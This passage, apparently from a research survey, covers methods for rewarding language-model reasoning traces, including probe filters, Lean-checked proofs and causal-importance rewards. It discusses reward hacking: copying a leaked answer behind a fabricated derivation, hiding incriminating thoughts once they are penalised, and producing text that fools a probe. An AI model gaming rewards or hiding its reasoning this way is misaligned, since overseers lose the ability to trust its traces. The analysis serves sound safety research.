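| GRPO | 26.7 | 21.4 | 12,382 |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 37.4 | 22.9 | 11,349 |
| GRPO with the probe filter | 7.6 | 18.3 | 11,875 |

The length penalty produced the shortest traces but made more of them performative, so penalizing length is no substitute for the filter. The filter also stopped the model from restating a finished solution under headings such as "Approach" and "Explanation", a sign of performative reasoning. Such headings appeared in 31 of the 43 most performative traces from ordinary GRPO and in none of the 131 traces after filtering.

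In Parekh and Goyal's main results, the filtered model is 37% accurate and the ordinary one 30%, but those figures are each run's best score on repeated checks during training. The table above uses the final models, each giving its most likely answer, and the filtered model solved 24 problems while the ordinary one solved 28. With one training run per condition, a difference of four problems doesn't show that the filter reduces accuracy, but there is no good evidence that it improves accuracy on these problems either.

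The paper's claim that the filter cuts performative text by 11% to 100% across four tests also sounds stronger than it is. The 100% reduction was on GSM8K, where the count fell from 3 traces in 500 to none. The reduction was only 11% on multi-step tool use, where such text was much more common.

The same probe shaped the training and measured the result, so independent checks matter. GPT-4.1, which had no access to the probe's scores, judged 49 of 100 programming traces free of performative text before filtering and 73 of 100 after it. In pairwise comparisons, a judge found more padding in the ordinary model's trace 57% of the time, which is not far from chance. On GSM8K that figure was 71%, even though the probe had flagged almost nothing there, so the probe and the judge may be detecting different kinds of padding.

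The definition of performative text also has a drawback, because it includes checks that confirm a right answer. Training that discourages these checks might also discourage ones that would have caught a mistake. A model that corrects its own wrong answer is not penalized, though, because the count starts only at the right answer.

### Steps that a program can check

Judging natural language requires a person or another model, but a program can check a formal proof. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use formal proofs for puzzles that give some premises and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. They translate the premises into Lean 4, a formal proof language, and the model writes its proofs in it.

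In one puzzle, the statement to prove or disprove is that a man called Elian has bad taste. The premises establish that he is experienced and sophisticated, and that if he is experienced, he can't be sophisticated and lack refinement. So he doesn't lack refinement. He either lacks refinement or has good taste, so he has good taste. He can't have both good and bad taste, so the statement is false. Lean accepts a proof of its negation only if every inference is valid.

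The model has to write three parts before its answer: a case for "true" with a proof, a case for "false" with a proof, and a case for "unknown" without one. Each part gets its own reward for reaching the correct verdict, for a proof that Lean accepts, and for agreeing with the proof's outcome and the final answer. If the model correctly answers "true" but Lean rejects its proof, that part gets credit for the verdict and nothing else. The advantage of token *t* in attempt *i* is then

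$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{whole}} + \lambda \sum_r M_{i,t,r}\, A_{i,r}^{\text{part}}$$

where *M* is 1 if the token belongs to part *r* and 0 otherwise. Ordinary GRPO has only the first term, which is the same for every token. Here a bad proof lowers the advantage of its own tokens without affecting the tokens of a good case elsewhere in the attempt.

These are average accuracies for Qwen3-8B on six sets of logic questions:

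| Set-up | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model, premises in English | 80.70 |
| Starting model, premises in Lean | 90.00 |
| With GRPO on random rewards | 91.94 |
| With GRPO on answers and format | 92.70 |
| With separate rewards for each part | 93.67 |
| With separate rewards and up to three repairs of failed proofs | 96.53 |

Most of the improvement comes from translating the premises, before any training. The separate rewards add only 0.97 points to GRPO's score, which could be due to chance with 1,700 questions. Even random rewards produced most of the gain from GRPO, as in the puzzling Qwen results described earlier.

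Better evidence for the method comes from tests in which Chen and colleagues assigned the rewards incorrectly. Spreading each part's reward over the whole attempt lowered accuracy to 90.76%, below GRPO with no such rewards. Assigning it to random stretches of text gave 86.86%, and swapping the rewards for the "true" and "false" cases gave 72.75%. In this setting, at least, detailed rewards helped only when they were assigned to the steps that earned them.

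Lean's checks are much more reliable than a language model's, but they cover less than the phrase "verified reasoning" suggests. Lean can't detect a mistranslated premise. It doesn't check the English reasoning that accompanies a proof, and a failed proof doesn't establish that the right answer is "unknown". The test also left out any problem that Chen and colleagues could not translate into valid Lean, and any true or false statement for which they had no accepted proof. Most of what people ask language models can't be translated into valid Lean.

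### Better-looking text

The main objection to grading traces is that a grader who sees only the text can be satisfied by better-looking text. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 60% of the time, but the right answer has leaked into the prompt. The developer adds a penalty of 0.5 for any trace that mentions copying it:

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | With the penalty |
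|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem itself | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Copies the answer and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Copies the answer and writes a derivation | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty gives honest work a higher reward than open copying, so training would reduce the copying if the model always mentioned the leak. But once a few attempts copy the answer without mentioning the leak, they get the highest reward, and GRPO makes them more common. The developer then can't tell from the traces that the model is copying. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising bad thoughts in a trace can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour rather than stop.

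Some developers therefore keep graders from seeing the trace, a practice OpenAI discusses in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). The reasoning is similar to the rule against training on a test set. If no reward depends on the trace's contents, the model gets no reward for leaving out an incriminating sentence, and the trace remains more useful as evidence. The protection is incomplete because the model uses the same parameters for traces and answers, so training it to write reassuring answers may also change how it writes traces.

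Leaving traces ungraded also has a drawback, because nothing then keeps them sound or even meaningful. The trace of Yu and colleagues' model, for example, shrank to a placeholder from the prompt. DeepSeek, by contrast, let some of DeepSeek-R1's rewards depend on the trace. There is also a safety argument for judging steps. Uesato and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for results may gain by corrupting how people measure them, whereas a model rewarded according to a person's judgment of each action has less to gain from later tampering.

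The two positions conflict less when the graded text is what the user asked for. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a grader for mathematical proofs and used it to reward a model that writes them. Someone who asks for a proof wants a sound one, however the model found it. The risk is greatest when people intend to use the trace as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

The repairs differ in how exposed they are to this risk. Worked examples avoid it during reinforcement learning, since no reward then depends on the trace, though a model may still have learned to imitate a teacher's candour without having any reasoning of its own to report. The sufficiency reward is fully exposed, because a derivation written to cover a copied answer would pass if a second model could follow it.

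The objection applies less to the causal-importance reward, because that reward depends on what the model answers when its reasoning trace is cut short. A model that copies a leaked answer can usually give it from the start, so it will score low however good its derivation looks. Other researchers use a similar measure to detect models that cheat on mathematics and programming tasks. The model might still learn to withhold the answer when its trace is cut short, and the reward would then no longer penalize the copying.

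During training, Parekh and Goyal's probe measures the activity of a frozen copy of the model, which depends only on the text of the attempt. The model being trained therefore can't evade the probe by changing its own internal activity, but it could still produce text that the probe misclassifies. They tested for this by cutting traces short again and comparing the new labels with the probe's scores. The probe distinguished the two kinds of trace perfectly before, during and after training. This is reassuring but surprising, because the probe scored 0.93 on the same kind of test when they first trained it. The filter could also remove useful admissions. If a model reached the right answer and only then wrote that it had seen the answer in a file, that sentence would count as performative.

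Lean is the hardest of these graders to fool because it rejects invalid proofs, however convincing they look. But a model that already had the answer could write a valid proof afterwards, and Lean would accept it. An accepted proof shows that the conclusion follows from the translated premises, whether or not the model reached its answer that way.
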